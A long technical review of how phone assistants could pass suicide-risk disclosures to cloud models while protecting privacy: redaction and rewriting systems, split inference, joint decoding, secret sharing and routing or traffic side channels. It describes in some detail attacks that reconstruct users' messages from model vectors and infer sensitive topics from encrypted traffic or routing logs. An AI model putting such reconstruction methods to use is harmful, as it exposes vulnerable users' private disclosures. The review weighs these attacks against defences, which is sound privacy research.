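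With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running locally, 7.5 per cent of the personal details leaked and 85.5 per cent of the answers met the standard. Without the cloud, the same model met the standard 81.5 per cent of the time, so escalation added only four percentage points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama, the same size as AFM 3 Core, leaked 25 per cent of the details and met the standard 61 per cent of the time. A 1-billion-parameter model leaked 39 per cent.

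Some rewrites changed the request itself. One replaced a request for help rewriting an email with a question about cheap transport. Another local model, Mistral Small, protected people's names more reliably than company names, which would be a serious fault for someone whose employer must never find out. Li and colleagues designed and tested PAPILLON for explicit identifiers, which is its main weakness. They point out that medical conditions are also private but harder to extract. A rewrite of the night-time message that dropped both names could therefore get a perfect privacy score even if it still mentioned the suicide attempt.

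In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) instead train a rewriter to keep the details the cloud needs and drop the rest. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether the way information is shared suits the context, rather than on the type of information. For example, a peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for computer code. Their benchmark has 3,167 requests, each with a list of essential details and a list of sensitive details that the task doesn't need.

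They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many rewrites and learns from a score for each. The score is −1 if any unneeded detail gets through. Otherwise it is

ρ^α × L,

where ρ is the share of essential details that the rewrite keeps, α is a number between 0 and 1, and L falls below 1 if the rewrite is too long. With an invented α of 0.5, a short rewrite that keeps half the essential details still scores 0.71 out of 1. One that keeps them all but lets a single unneeded detail through scores −1. Training therefore pushes the model to drop a detail when in doubt, which is a dangerous habit if the detail is a sign of suicide risk.

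The trained rewriter, which has 3 billion parameters, let an unneeded detail through in 8 per cent of general requests and 4 per cent of medical ones. But it kept only 60 per cent of the essential details in the general requests and 71 per cent in the medical ones. The medical test used exam questions, and when an 8-billion-parameter local model wrote the final answers, accuracy rose from 61 per cent without the cloud to 67 per cent with it. GPT-4o scored about 80 per cent when given the full questions.

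Presidio, a standard redaction tool that looks for fixed types of detail such as names and dates, did nearly as well on the medical questions. GPT-4o answered 64 per cent of them correctly after Presidio's redaction, and even fewer unneeded details leaked. But on general requests, Presidio let at least one unneeded detail through 90 per cent of the time.

All these leakage rates depend on what the researchers count as a leak. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini look for subtler problems, such as combinations of clues that could identify someone. It found at least one problem in 68 per cent of the prompts their own rewriter produced.

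### Marking details instead of rewriting them

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the local model a narrower task. A model with 4 billion parameters proposes which pieces of text to hide and which typed placeholder to use for each. Ordinary software checks whether reversing the replacements restores the original text, adds the pairs to a registry on the device and makes all the replacements. The cloud model plans with the placeholders. For example, it can tell the device to subtract RENT from BALANCE without knowing either amount. The device fills in the real values, runs the calculation and hides any private details in the result before sending it back to the cloud model.

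The registry would be useful in a long conversation about a crisis. Once it contains "Dr Mensah", the software hides that name in every later message, even if the model fails to detect it again, though it could still miss a misspelling. The software only swaps marked text for placeholders, so it can't change "I tried" to "I thought about trying".

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and on open-ended research tasks. Three large models listed the private details in each request, and software counted how many still appeared word for word in the text sent to the cloud. PAAC leaked about 11 per cent of these details on the customer-service tasks and 20 per cent on the research tasks. PAPILLON leaked between 87 and 95 per cent in the same tests, far more than in Li and colleagues' own tests. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, PAPILLON had a smaller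 local model and had to hide private details without losing the structure that the cloud model needed to use its tools. Since leakage varies this much between kinds of request, none of these rates is a good guide to leakage from disclosures.

The protection also made PAAC less accurate. On the shop tasks, accuracy fell from 90 per cent without it to 59 per cent under the strictest privacy setting. PAAC's main weakness is that any detail the small model misses goes to the cloud unchanged. The placeholders also show what type of detail they replace, so a label such as SUICIDE-ATTEMPT-1 would hide almost nothing.

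Yuan and colleagues would rather mask too much than too little, because they regard excessive masking as recoverable and a leak as permanent. This makes sense for a shop order, where the customer can try again. But if the phone masks a user's earlier suicide attempt and the cloud model underestimates the danger as a result, the user may come to harm before the mistake can be corrected.

### Hiding what the request is about

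Removing names leaves the subject of a request visible, and in the night-time message the subject is the main secret. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a cloud model to guess the setting and purpose of 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgets and programming problems. Even after a local model had removed the names and numbers, the cloud model's first guess was right 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

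The PriCon system disguises the whole task. A local model restates the problem as mathematics, then writes an unrelated story around it. In one example, sharing scarce medical supplies among hospitals becomes sharing computer chips among jobs that train AI models. The local model can also change the type of problem, such as by turning it into a search for the cheapest route through a network. The cloud solves the disguised problem, and the device translates the solution back using a private list that matches each disguised element to the original.

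With the full disguise, the cloud model's first guess was almost never right. Every subtask succeeded with this and every other method, though harder tasks might reveal a loss of quality. The disguise required about seven exchanges with the cloud per task and roughly four to five times as many tokens as asking directly. One of the "local" models was GPT-4o mini, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, so the experiment doesn't show that a phone could do the same.

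Wang and colleagues say that PriCon doesn't suit questions whose answers depend on their context, such as those about the effects of a medicine. It doesn't suit disclosures for the same reason. If the phone disguised the night-time message as a story about a failing machine, the cloud would return advice about machines, and a guard model there wouldn't flag it. PriCon could still help with a practical problem, such as fitting weekly appointments around work shifts without revealing what they are for.

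### When the private detail is the warning sign

Removing the employer's name from the night-time message does little harm to the answer, but removing the earlier attempt might change how dangerous the situation seems. Published redaction instructions differ on such details. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) includes a privacy-first prompt that instructs a model to prefer removing or replacing health details, and to keep a detail only if it is the question itself rather than context. A model following this prompt would probably remove the attempt. *From Patient Burdens to User Agency* (2025), which concerns online medical consultations, describes a local model instructed to leave clinically relevant information intact.

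Huang and colleagues' rule, to send only what the task needs, doesn't settle what to remove here, because the adult asks for nothing in particular. The attempt may seem unnecessary for writing a kind reply, but it is essential for judging the danger. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to tell their partner about their father's schizophrenia, and adds that they are terrified, between jobs and running through their savings. The rewriter keeps the father's diagnosis and drops the rest. That is enough to answer the question, but anyone looking for signs of distress would want the dropped details. Peart and colleagues wrote conversations that scatter hints of trouble among requests for recipes. A rewriter that followed the rule perfectly would send only the recipe requests.

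The same problem arises in cases of abuse. The woman whose husband searches her phone wants to stop him from tracking her. If the phone sends only "How do I stop someone tracking my phone?", the request leaves out that he checks it most nights, and the cloud model may recommend steps that would alert him.

No published experiment seems to have measured how much redacting a text reduces a model's ability to detect suicide risk in it. The closest study uses speech. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents, 53 per cent of whom were at risk according to a clinical interview. Detection was 70.2 per cent accurate with the original voices, 68.0 per cent with the best single method of disguising them and 69.2 per cent with two methods combined. The test set contained only about 120 recordings, too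 few to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. The methods also aim to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the words, so an employer's name spoken in a recording would generally still be audible.

Research on other kinds of danger suggests that removing names does less damage than removing context. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), a study of phone scams, found that replacing names and similar details with placeholders barely lowered detection, while a method that removed more detail lowered it further. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), which tested answers to questions related to eating disorders, found that high-risk answers were about twice as common when models saw only the question as when they also saw a short biography of the user. However, the biography made reliance on narrow or stereotyped views of eating disorders somewhat more of a problem.

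*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* found that software could detect suicide risk from interviews even without direct disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Deleting the most explicit sentence from a request would therefore leave some evidence for a guard model to detect, but it also wouldn't reliably hide the risk from the provider.

Even a moderate loss would matter, because it would add to the crises the phone already misses. In the earlier illustration, where the phone and a cloud guard together caught 85.5 per cent of crises, lowering the guard's recall from 95 to 85 per cent would reduce the share caught to 76.5 per cent.

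Researchers could measure the loss directly. They would need crisis messages and whole conversations with labels from clinicians, along with many ordinary ones. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) offers a starting point, since it provides a clinician's severity labels for Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Writers would then add realistic but invented names, employers and places. Each text would need at least these versions:

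- the original
- names replaced by placeholders
- names and health history removed
- an abstraction written by a phone-sized model
- a control with as many words deleted at random as the redaction removed

The test would run every version through the same guard models at a fixed false-alarm rate. Clinicians who had not seen the originals would rate the apparent danger and the quality of the replies. Suppose that, out of all the crises, redaction made a guard miss 7 per cent that it had caught before and catch 2 per cent that it had missed (both figures are invented). A test with about 280 crises would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

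### Could someone still recognise the writer?

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls redaction and similar techniques "a misplaced sense of safety". It argues that lists of sensitive words miss what a passage reveals as a whole, and that these techniques can't withstand a motivated attacker. *PromptGraph* (2026) notes that most existing methods assess each piece of text separately. A detail that seems harmless alone can identify someone when combined with others.

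Suppose the adult mentions their town and their job later in the conversation. If the town has 40,000 adults and 1 in 400 of them does that job, 100 people match. If 1 in 25 of those people has ever attempted suicide, only four match all three details. A colleague who read the conversation might be able to identify the adult from those details alone.

A single remaining detail can be enough to make a person recognisable. *Anonpsy* (2026) describes a system that rewrites psychiatric case histories so that readers can't recognise the patient. Two raters still thought one rewritten case was recognisable because it kept a diagnosis of Lyme disease, which is rare in such cases. Raters also often found that a language model's rewrites resembled the original stories when made without Anonpsy's extra steps. A phone's model could also leave abstracted requests too close to the originals.

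Writing style can also give away who wrote a request. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) lists slang, abbreviations and filler words among the features that can identify someone. Placeholders leave all of these in the text. Abstraction removes most of them, because a model rewrites the request in its own words. But a sudden change in how someone writes may be a sign of distress, and abstraction can remove that sign too.

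Redaction protects the user least from the provider when the request is tied to the user's account, because the provider knows who sent it. It is more useful against people who later see the text without the account, such as staff who review samples or lawyers who obtain logs.

### What the small model has to get right

To decide which details matter to someone's safety, the phone's model has to understand the danger, which is where small models are weakest. A model that misses a hint of suicide may remove it as irrelevant, so the cloud model never receives it. This error is harder to correct than an ordinary wrong answer because the rewritten request looks complete.

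Rewriting can also add false details. Huang and colleagues found that 7.2 per cent of rewrites, across the methods they compared, contained sensitive details that were not in the original. Their own rewriter invented a pet Chihuahua for a child with a possible heart problem. If a user wrote about suicide, an invented plan could cause a false alarm, and a rewrite that changed a past attempt to a passing thought could make the cloud model less careful.

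For disclosures, PAAC's method of marking details therefore seems safer than free rewriting. The phone would first check the original text for danger. If it found any, it would replace names, employers and addresses but leave the health history in the user's own words. It could also attach the result of this check, so that a redaction mistake wouldn't hide a danger it had already detected. The cloud would receive the night-time message with EMPLOYER-1 and DOCTOR-1 in place of the two names, but the mentions of the earlier attempt and the wish not to be alive would remain.

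## Can the device send partial computations instead of words?

Even after redaction, the night-time message reveals to the cloud that its writer does not want to be alive. In split inference, the device runs the first part of a large model and sends the resulting numbers, instead of text, to the cloud, which continues the computation.

### One message through a split model

A language model breaks a message into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector for "alive" comes to reflect the "don't want to be" that precedes it. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

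In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) splits the 32 layers of Mistral 7B between a local computer and a server. The local computer looks up each token's vector and runs the first two layers, the server runs the next 28, and the local computer runs the last two and picks the next token. Each vector is about 8 kilobytes, so a 100-token message starts with an upload of about 800 kilobytes. After that, every token of the reply needs a round trip to the server. Each token took 120 milliseconds on average, including 77 on the network. The local computer's desktop graphics card could run the whole model by itself nearly five times faster, so the test doesn't show how a phone would perform.

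In this design, the server can count the tokens and read each token's vector as it enters and leaves the server's layers, but it never receives the words. It stores intermediate results during the conversation and deletes them after five minutes of inactivity.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement in which the cloud runs all the remaining layers and picks the tokens itself, so it can read the reply. An answer that begins "I'm so sorry you feel you don't want to be alive" would reveal what the user disclosed, no matter how well the device had hidden the message.

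### Turning the vectors back into text

The vectors look meaningless to a person, but Nikolaou and colleagues have proved that different messages almost always produce different vectors. Anyone with a copy of the device's layers can therefore search for the text that produces a given set of vectors. Fan and Wang start with random vectors as a guess at the text, run them through the device's layers and compare the result with what the device sent. Their program adjusts the guess up to 2,000 times to reduce the difference, then replaces each vector in the guess with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary.

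With five layers on the device and no other protection, this attack recovered between 92 and 99.9 per cent of the tokens in patients' questions to doctors, depending on the model. Running more layers on the device reduced recovery only gradually. When the device also set half of the numbers to zero, the attack recovered 99.6 per cent of tokens after two layers, 91 per cent after five and 76 per cent after seven.

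An attacker can also train a decoder, a small network that learns from examples which token a vector came from. Cunningham's decoder recovered 59 per cent of tokens after two layers, 44 per cent after four and 35 per cent after eight. It had only about 880 training examples and guessed each token without considering its neighbours, so a better decoder would probably recover more. The test set had only 221 examples, and the results varied by about ten percentage points between runs.

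Cunningham's privacy argument assumes that the cloud has no copy of the local layers. That could be true of a hospital that trains its own layers. But a company that offers a phone assistant would normally supply both the phone's layers and the cloud model, so it would already have what Fan and Wang's attack requires.

Fan and Wang estimate that the attack takes 20 to 40 seconds for a 100-token message on one high-end gaming graphics card, although messages took about seven minutes each in a test with a larger model. That would be expensive for reading everybody's messages, but not for reading one that a court had asked about. A provider that only wanted to know who was suicidal might not need to reconstruct any text. The vectors must carry the meaning of the message for the cloud model to answer it, so a classifier could probably detect the danger from them directly. This helps safety, because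 a guard model in the cloud loses none of the context that redaction might remove, but it also means that unprotected vectors offer little privacy.

The device can add random noise to the vectors before sending them. Fan and Wang tested this on the same medical questions with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 4. They also tested their own defence, PriPert, which zeroes the numbers whose loss most disrupts reconstruction.

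| Protection | Tokens recovered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with variance 0.0001 | 98.6% | 2.58 |
| Noise with variance 0.01 | 98.5% | 2.15 |
| Noise with variance 0.1 | 90.8% | 2.10 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| PriPert, half the numbers removed | 36.3% | 2.17 |
| PriPert, 90 per cent removed | 4.4% | 1.52 |

Noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the answers. PriPert did much better, but the attack still recovered a third of the tokens, which may be enough to show what a message is about. Fan and Wang found medical questions harder to protect than general ones, probably because unusual words are easier to recover, so the name of a drug or diagnosis might be among the first to leak. With a 30-billion-parameter model, closer to the kind a phone would send requests to, the attack recovered 44 per cent of tokens even after PriPert had removed half the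 numbers.

PriPert also harmed the completeness of the smaller model's medical answers more than their tone. A reply to a disclosure could therefore still sound kind but leave out important advice.

### When two models write the reply together

Joint decoding keeps a complete small model on the device and gives it the private text. The large model in the cloud sees only a public question. Before each word of the reply, both models compute a probability for every possible next token, and the system combines them:

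p = α × p(cloud) + (1 − α) × p(device).

*Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sets α to 0.3, which gives the device's model more weight than the cloud model. If the device's model gave "psychiatrist" a probability of 0.5 and the cloud model gave it 0.1 (invented figures), the combined probability would be 0.38.

Either the device or the cloud can combine the two sets of probabilities. If the device uploads its probabilities, the cloud can see that the private text makes "psychiatrist" likely, even if the reply never uses the word. If the cloud instead sends its probabilities to the device, the device combines them with its own and returns only the chosen token. The cloud needs that token to continue the reply, and it can work out which words are likely to come next.

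The audit used 1,000 medical questions, each with a private passage in which the team had marked the details needed for the answer, such as "respiratory depression". The team counted how many of the marked tokens appeared among the 100 most likely candidates at any step. Sharing probabilities exposed 56.6 per cent of them, and sharing only tokens exposed 43.0 per cent. Some would probably have appeared anyway, since 100 candidates at every step can add up to thousands of tokens and the answer may be partly guessable from the question. But when the team asked the cloud model to reconstruct the passages from these lists, it recovered 41 per cent of the words with shared probabilities and 39 per cent with shared tokens.

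Their defence, CoVEIL, decides at each step what to send. It scores each candidate by how much it helps the reply, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the probabilities the device and the cloud assign to it, because a large gap suggests that the private text caused the difference. When the device shared probabilities, CoVEIL reduced the exposure of marked tokens by 76 per cent on the medical questions and by 87 per cent on a set of commonsense questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the device shared tokens, exposure on the medical questions fell only from 43.0 to 40.4 per cent. The device has to send a token at every step, and at the strongest setting CoVEIL chose such unlikely tokens that accuracy fell from 59 to 20 per cent.

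The larger reductions probably overstate the protection because they measure only what the probabilities reveal. When the device uploads probabilities, the cloud also sees the finished reply, and a curious provider could use both. Zhang and colleagues don't claim any formal guarantee for CoVEIL.

Joint decoding also needs a public question that can be separated from the private text. The night-time message doesn't contain one, because the whole message is a private disclosure. If the cloud model saw only an instruction to write a kind reply, it could help with the wording but do little to assess the danger.

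### A faster split, with little evidence of privacy

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, try to make split inference faster. A small module on the device drafts several tokens ahead and the cloud checks them together, which reduces the number of round trips between them. The cloud also leaves out the probabilities of tokens that don't belong to the language of the conversation.

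They tested a model of about 7 billion parameters on a server with an NVIDIA H20 graphics card, over a connection with a 20-millisecond round trip and a limit of 100 megabits per second. Their system took 46 per cent less time per token than a basic split system on a computer with a consumer graphics card, 29 per cent less on one without, and 27 per cent less on a small ARM device with 8 gigabytes of memory. The ARM device, the closest of the three to a phone, still needed 21 seconds for a 128-token reply. Their system was also faster than sending the text to the cloud, but their cloud-only version took about 240 milliseconds per token, much slower than the 30 to 60 tokens a second (roughly 17 to 33 milliseconds per token) that Cunningham gives as typical for a commercial cloud service.

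The paper demonstrates much less about privacy. It lists what the cloud receives under each system, and the new system does not send the original text. But Li and colleagues did not try to reconstruct messages from what it does send. In the procedure they describe, the device sends the vectors before any of the model's main layers have run, which is even earlier than in Fan and Wang's tests. The device also sends the cloud each token of the reply. Encryption protects this data from network observers, but the cloud decrypts it to do its share of the work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no formal guarantee and recommend stronger measures for high-risk uses.

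### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

Cryptography can give a much stronger guarantee. In secret sharing, the device splits every number into two random-looking parts and gives one to each of two parties. For example, if the arithmetic wraps round at 100, the device could split 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107 and wrap round to 7. Neither part alone reveals anything about the number, but the guarantee fails if one party obtains both. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and some steps in a language model require a great many multiplications.

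Cunningham estimates that computation of this kind is 8 to 50 times slower than ordinary processing. Homomorphic encryption, in which a server computes directly on encrypted numbers, is 100 to 1,000 times slower. Confidential computing, which relies on protected hardware, is only two to three times slower.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, apply secret sharing to the router. The two parties in their system, PPRoute, are the user and the routing company. A small text encoder turns the request into a vector, and the router picks the model whose vector fits best after allowing for its price. Much of the delay comes from exponentials inside the encoder, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. They then retrained the encoder to imitate the original.

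These changes reduced the time per request from more than three minutes to between 8 and 10 seconds, with almost no loss of routing quality. Choosing the model took only about 0.25 seconds of that time, but it required 10 megabytes of traffic and 52 rounds of messages. Wu and colleagues assumed a connection of 20 gigabytes per second and didn't name the processor. On a connection with an 80-millisecond round trip, similar to Cunningham's, the 52 rounds would add about four seconds. PPRoute hides the request only from the router, and the chosen model still has to read it.

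*FuseFSS* (2026) uses faster hardware, with the parts held by two servers that each have an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. It tests BERT-large, an older model that can classify text but isn't built to write replies. Processing 128 tokens took 3.0 seconds, about a quarter less time than the best comparable system, and required 2.4 gigabytes of traffic. That run also needed 37 gigabytes of keys, which took another 2.5 seconds to generate. A phone would send only the two sets of parts, so most of the burden would fall on whoever ran the servers.

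### Could an encrypted check find people in danger?

These methods suit a danger classifier better than a conversation. The classifier reads the message once and returns a single label, while generating a reply takes a pass through a much larger model for every token. At the speed of FuseFSS, checking a hypothetical one million short messages a day would require about 35 pairs of graphics cards running continuously, not counting the time to generate keys. The servers would also exchange about 2.4 petabytes of data a day, which may be harder to handle than the computation.

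An encrypted guard model could check every message without the provider reading any of them, so the cloud would no longer depend on the phone to detect a crisis first.

But a guard run under encryption would improve detection only if it were better than the phone's own guard and too large to run there. BERT-large has about 340 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as AFM 3 Core, so a phone could run a classifier of that size faster and without sending anything. Encryption would still let a company keep its classifier secret. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *FuseFSS* tested messages from people in crisis, and a check limited to 128 tokens would miss signs scattered over a long conversation.

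The designers must also decide whether the phone or the provider receives the result. If the servers return their parts of the label only to the phone, the phone can combine them, show a crisis line and ask whether the user wants a stronger model. The provider learns nothing, but nobody else can act if the user ignores the screen. If the provider receives the label, it learns that a particular user may be suicidal. Most alarms would probably be false, as in the earlier illustration of a million conversations, and a reviewer who saw only the label could not tell which were real. Before sending anyone to help, the reviewer would have to ask the user or read what the user wrote.

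## What does the routing decision itself reveal?

Encryption and split inference are meant to hide the words of a request, but an observer may still see that the phone sent one, when, and to which service. If the phone escalates to the cloud mainly when it detects a crisis, an observer who sees the escalation can infer that the user may be in danger. This is a routing side channel, in which a request's destination reveals information about its content.

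Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of requests concern a crisis, and that the router escalates 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of all others. Out of 10,000 requests, it escalates 90 of the 100 crisis requests and 495 of the other 9,900. Someone who sees a single escalation can therefore put the chance of a crisis at 90 in 585, or about 15 per cent.

An escalation is 18 times as likely for a crisis as for another request. Each independent escalation multiplies the odds of a crisis by this number, the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99, so two such escalations for the same person raise them to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77 per cent.

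But one person's escalations are rarely independent. A student writing a thesis on suicide may set off the detector every day. Suppose a tenth of the users who are not in crisis cause all the false alarms, and the phone escalates half of their requests. Two escalations then raise the probability to only about 25 per cent.

The leak also shrinks if the phone uses the cloud for many other requests. If it escalated half of all ordinary requests because they were long or difficult, one escalation would raise the probability from 1 per cent to only 1.8 per cent. Sending crises to a special model or server removes this protection if an observer can recognise the destination.

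A rule that puts privacy first can reveal that a message is sensitive by keeping it off the cloud. PRISM, for instance, keeps the most sensitive messages on the device, so an observer who knows that someone is using such an assistant but sees no traffic could guess that the subject is private.

### Who can see the route?

A provider that can read the message learns little more from its route. The route matters when redaction, encryption or a private cloud hides the message from the provider, and to people who never had access to the text.

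Many companies connect their apps to AI models through a gateway, which is software that passes requests on and records who used what. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, an October 2026 preprint, surveys eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six let an operator turn off content logging and still record each request's model, time and caller. OpenRouter and LiteLLM keep this record by default. In OpenRouter organisations, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests. By default, LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs, so this record can remain for years after the conversation.

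The adult who writes at one in the morning fears their employer most. If they used a company assistant with a separate crisis model, an administrator could see a call to that model under their name at that hour, even with content logging off. Billing staff usually see less, such as daily totals for each model, but some platforms let them break these down by person. If ordinary requests stay on the phone, the gateway logs only the escalations, which makes an unusual one easier to notice.

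Someone who runs a workplace's Wi-Fi may be able to link the encrypted traffic to a particular employee's device without access to the gateway.

### A study of 1.7 million real requests

The preprint also measures how much existing routers reveal. Its single author ran real requests from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, through routers that choose between a strong and a weak model. The author set each router to send half of the non-sensitive requests to the strong model, then checked how often it sent sensitive ones there.

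Sensitive requests also differ from others in length, which many logs record. To find what the route reveals beyond length, the study compares each category with other requests of similar length. For example, RouteLLM sent 29.7 per cent of the self-harm requests to the strong model, 24 percentage points less than the estimated 53.5 per cent for ordinary requests with the same mix of lengths.

The author preregistered the main predictions, recording them before each analysis, but did so in a private repository that outsiders can't check. The author chose the post hoc analyses after seeing earlier results. The medical results are exploratory, even where the author preregistered the test, because the language models that labelled those requests failed a preregistered accuracy check.

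| Requests | RouteLLM gap | notdiamond-0001 gap | Status of the RouteLLM result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, all in the replication | −24 points | −10 points | Preregistered, and met its criterion |
| Self-harm, new prompts only | −19 points | −3 points | Post hoc |
| Medical | −33 points | −15 points | Preregistered test, but exploratory because of the labels |
| Sexual | +10 points | −5 points | Secondary; the gap narrowly exceeded the predicted maximum |

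The post hoc figure for self-harm is probably the better estimate, because people repeat prompts in public chat logs and some of the replication requests had already appeared in the exploratory data. It is based on only 164 different prompts, and the gap could plausibly be from 12 to 26 points. For notdiamond-0001, an older router, the gap on new prompts was too small to distinguish from zero.

RouteLLM favours the weak model for self-harm requests, so an observer who sees it choose that model has slightly more reason to suspect that a request concerns self-harm. If 1 per cent of all requests concerned self-harm, seeing that choice would raise the probability for a given request to about 1.4 per cent. A router built to escalate crises would reveal far more, because it would deliberately separate them from other requests.

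An observer can learn more from a longer record of routing decisions. The study tested whether an observer could pick out people who often ask medical questions by counting how many of their first 20 requests went to the strong model. It compared users for whom at least a fifth of requests were medical with users who made no medical requests. The count gave an AUC of 0.71, so given one user of each kind, the observer would rank them correctly about 71 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and request length alone scored 0.54.

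This was the preregistered main test of inference about users, and it missed its threshold of 0.75. The result is also exploratory because of the medical labels. A third router, which sorts requests by subject, scored 0.92, but its own labels helped determine which requests counted as medical, so that score is an upper estimate. The study did not test whether routes could identify users who write about self-harm.

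A simulation in which each routing decision depended only on the subject of the request predicted an AUC of 0.83, but the actual AUC was 0.71. The routers treated some people's requests differently whatever they asked about. This supports the doubt about multiplying likelihood ratios as though escalations were independent.

A bill that shows only the total number of strong-model requests can reveal nearly as much as an itemised log. In a separate split of the same users, an observer with only the total scored 0.72, and one with the log scored 0.74. Both figures are exploratory.

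The study examined routers that choose between two cloud models, not phones that choose between a local model and a server. Its self-harm labels came from an automatic moderation system, and nobody read the messages to check them. The study gives good reason to treat routing records as private data, but its percentages can't be used to predict what Siri or an Android app would leak.

### What can someone learn from encrypted traffic?

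Cloud assistants usually stream an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its approximate size or timing. Answers about the same subject tend to use similar words and have similar lengths, so their traffic can form a recognisable pattern.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used this pattern to find conversations about whether money laundering is legal. They sent 28 models 100 versions of the question, many times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

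For 17 of the models, McDonald and Bar Or project that an observer could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. They recommend reading this projection cautiously because it extends results from a much smaller test. The test questions were also close variants of each other, and disclosures vary far more. But many assistants reply to disclosures with similar wording and the same crisis line, which could make those replies easier to recognise.

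All the measurements predate the protections that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft have introduced. According to Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk*, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure now add random text to each piece of a streamed answer to mask its length. Microsoft warned that an observer who collected several conversations from one user might do better than the original tests suggest.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether traffic reveals which model answered. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions in total. Their classifier used only traffic statistics and identified the right model 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It could also distinguish two models built on the same base, because further training had changed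 how one of them answered. Accuracy was still 92 per cent with 20 possible models.

An observer might therefore recognise a special crisis model even if it shared an address with the provider's general model. The classifier also used the response traffic to sort requests into six types, with 67 per cent accuracy. The types were tasks such as summarising and writing code, and none concerned health or a crisis.

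Pouryousef and colleagues tested under conditions that favoured the observer. They ran the models on their own servers, trained the classifier on every model it might encounter and assumed that an observer could tell where each interaction began and ended. Traffic from a phone that is also syncing photos and playing music would be harder to classify. But where ordinary requests stay on the phone, the observer may not need to identify a model, since any traffic to the assistant's server reveals that a request was escalated.

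### Padding the traffic

Padding adds meaningless data to packets to make them more alike. A server can also group several tokens into one packet or insert fake packets between the real ones. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the classifier scored about 98 out of 100, and each method lowered that by only 3.5 to 4.8 points. The fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tested.

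Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, explain theoretically why padding often hides less than hoped. They prove that some information must leak if two kinds of activity produce measurably different traffic, the observer can still measure that traffic, and the system changes it only slightly. The proof does not cover a system that pads everything to the same size and sends it at a constant rate, which can hide much more but uses more data and makes users wait. Even a less drastic web-browsing defence that they cite uses 31 per cent more data and adds 34 per cent to the delay.

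Padding barely reduces safety, since a person in crisis still gets the stronger model, perhaps a fraction of a second later. But it hides only what a request and its answer look like on the network. The network observer can still see that the phone contacted the server, unless something else disguises that (Apple sends PCC requests through a relay for a related reason). Padding also doesn't change what a gateway logs.

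### Hiding the route itself

To hide the escalation, the designer has to escalate more requests from people who are not in crisis or fewer from people who are. The table shows several ways of doing this in the invented example, where 1 per cent of requests concern a crisis.

| Defence | Crises that reach the cloud | Other requests that seem to reach it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a crisis after one escalation |
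|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 18 | 15% |
| Equal rates, with the same total traffic | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1 | 1% |
| Flip a quarter of decisions | 70% | 27.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Decoys for 30% of local requests | 90% | 33.5% | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| Send everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |

*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* tests a rule that sends the same share of every category to the strong model, among requests of similar length. With perfect labels, the rule removed the gap for medical requests, but with labels from a lightweight classifier it removed only about half of it. In a post hoc test on benchmark questions, the rule changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a router used only to save money could adopt this defence with little loss of accuracy.

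Escalating crises and ordinary requests at equal rates would defeat the purpose of a crisis router. If total traffic to the cloud stayed the same, the phone would escalate only about 6 of every 100 crises, compared with 90 before. Escalating 90 per cent of all requests would restore the original crisis rate but expose most ordinary requests to the cloud.

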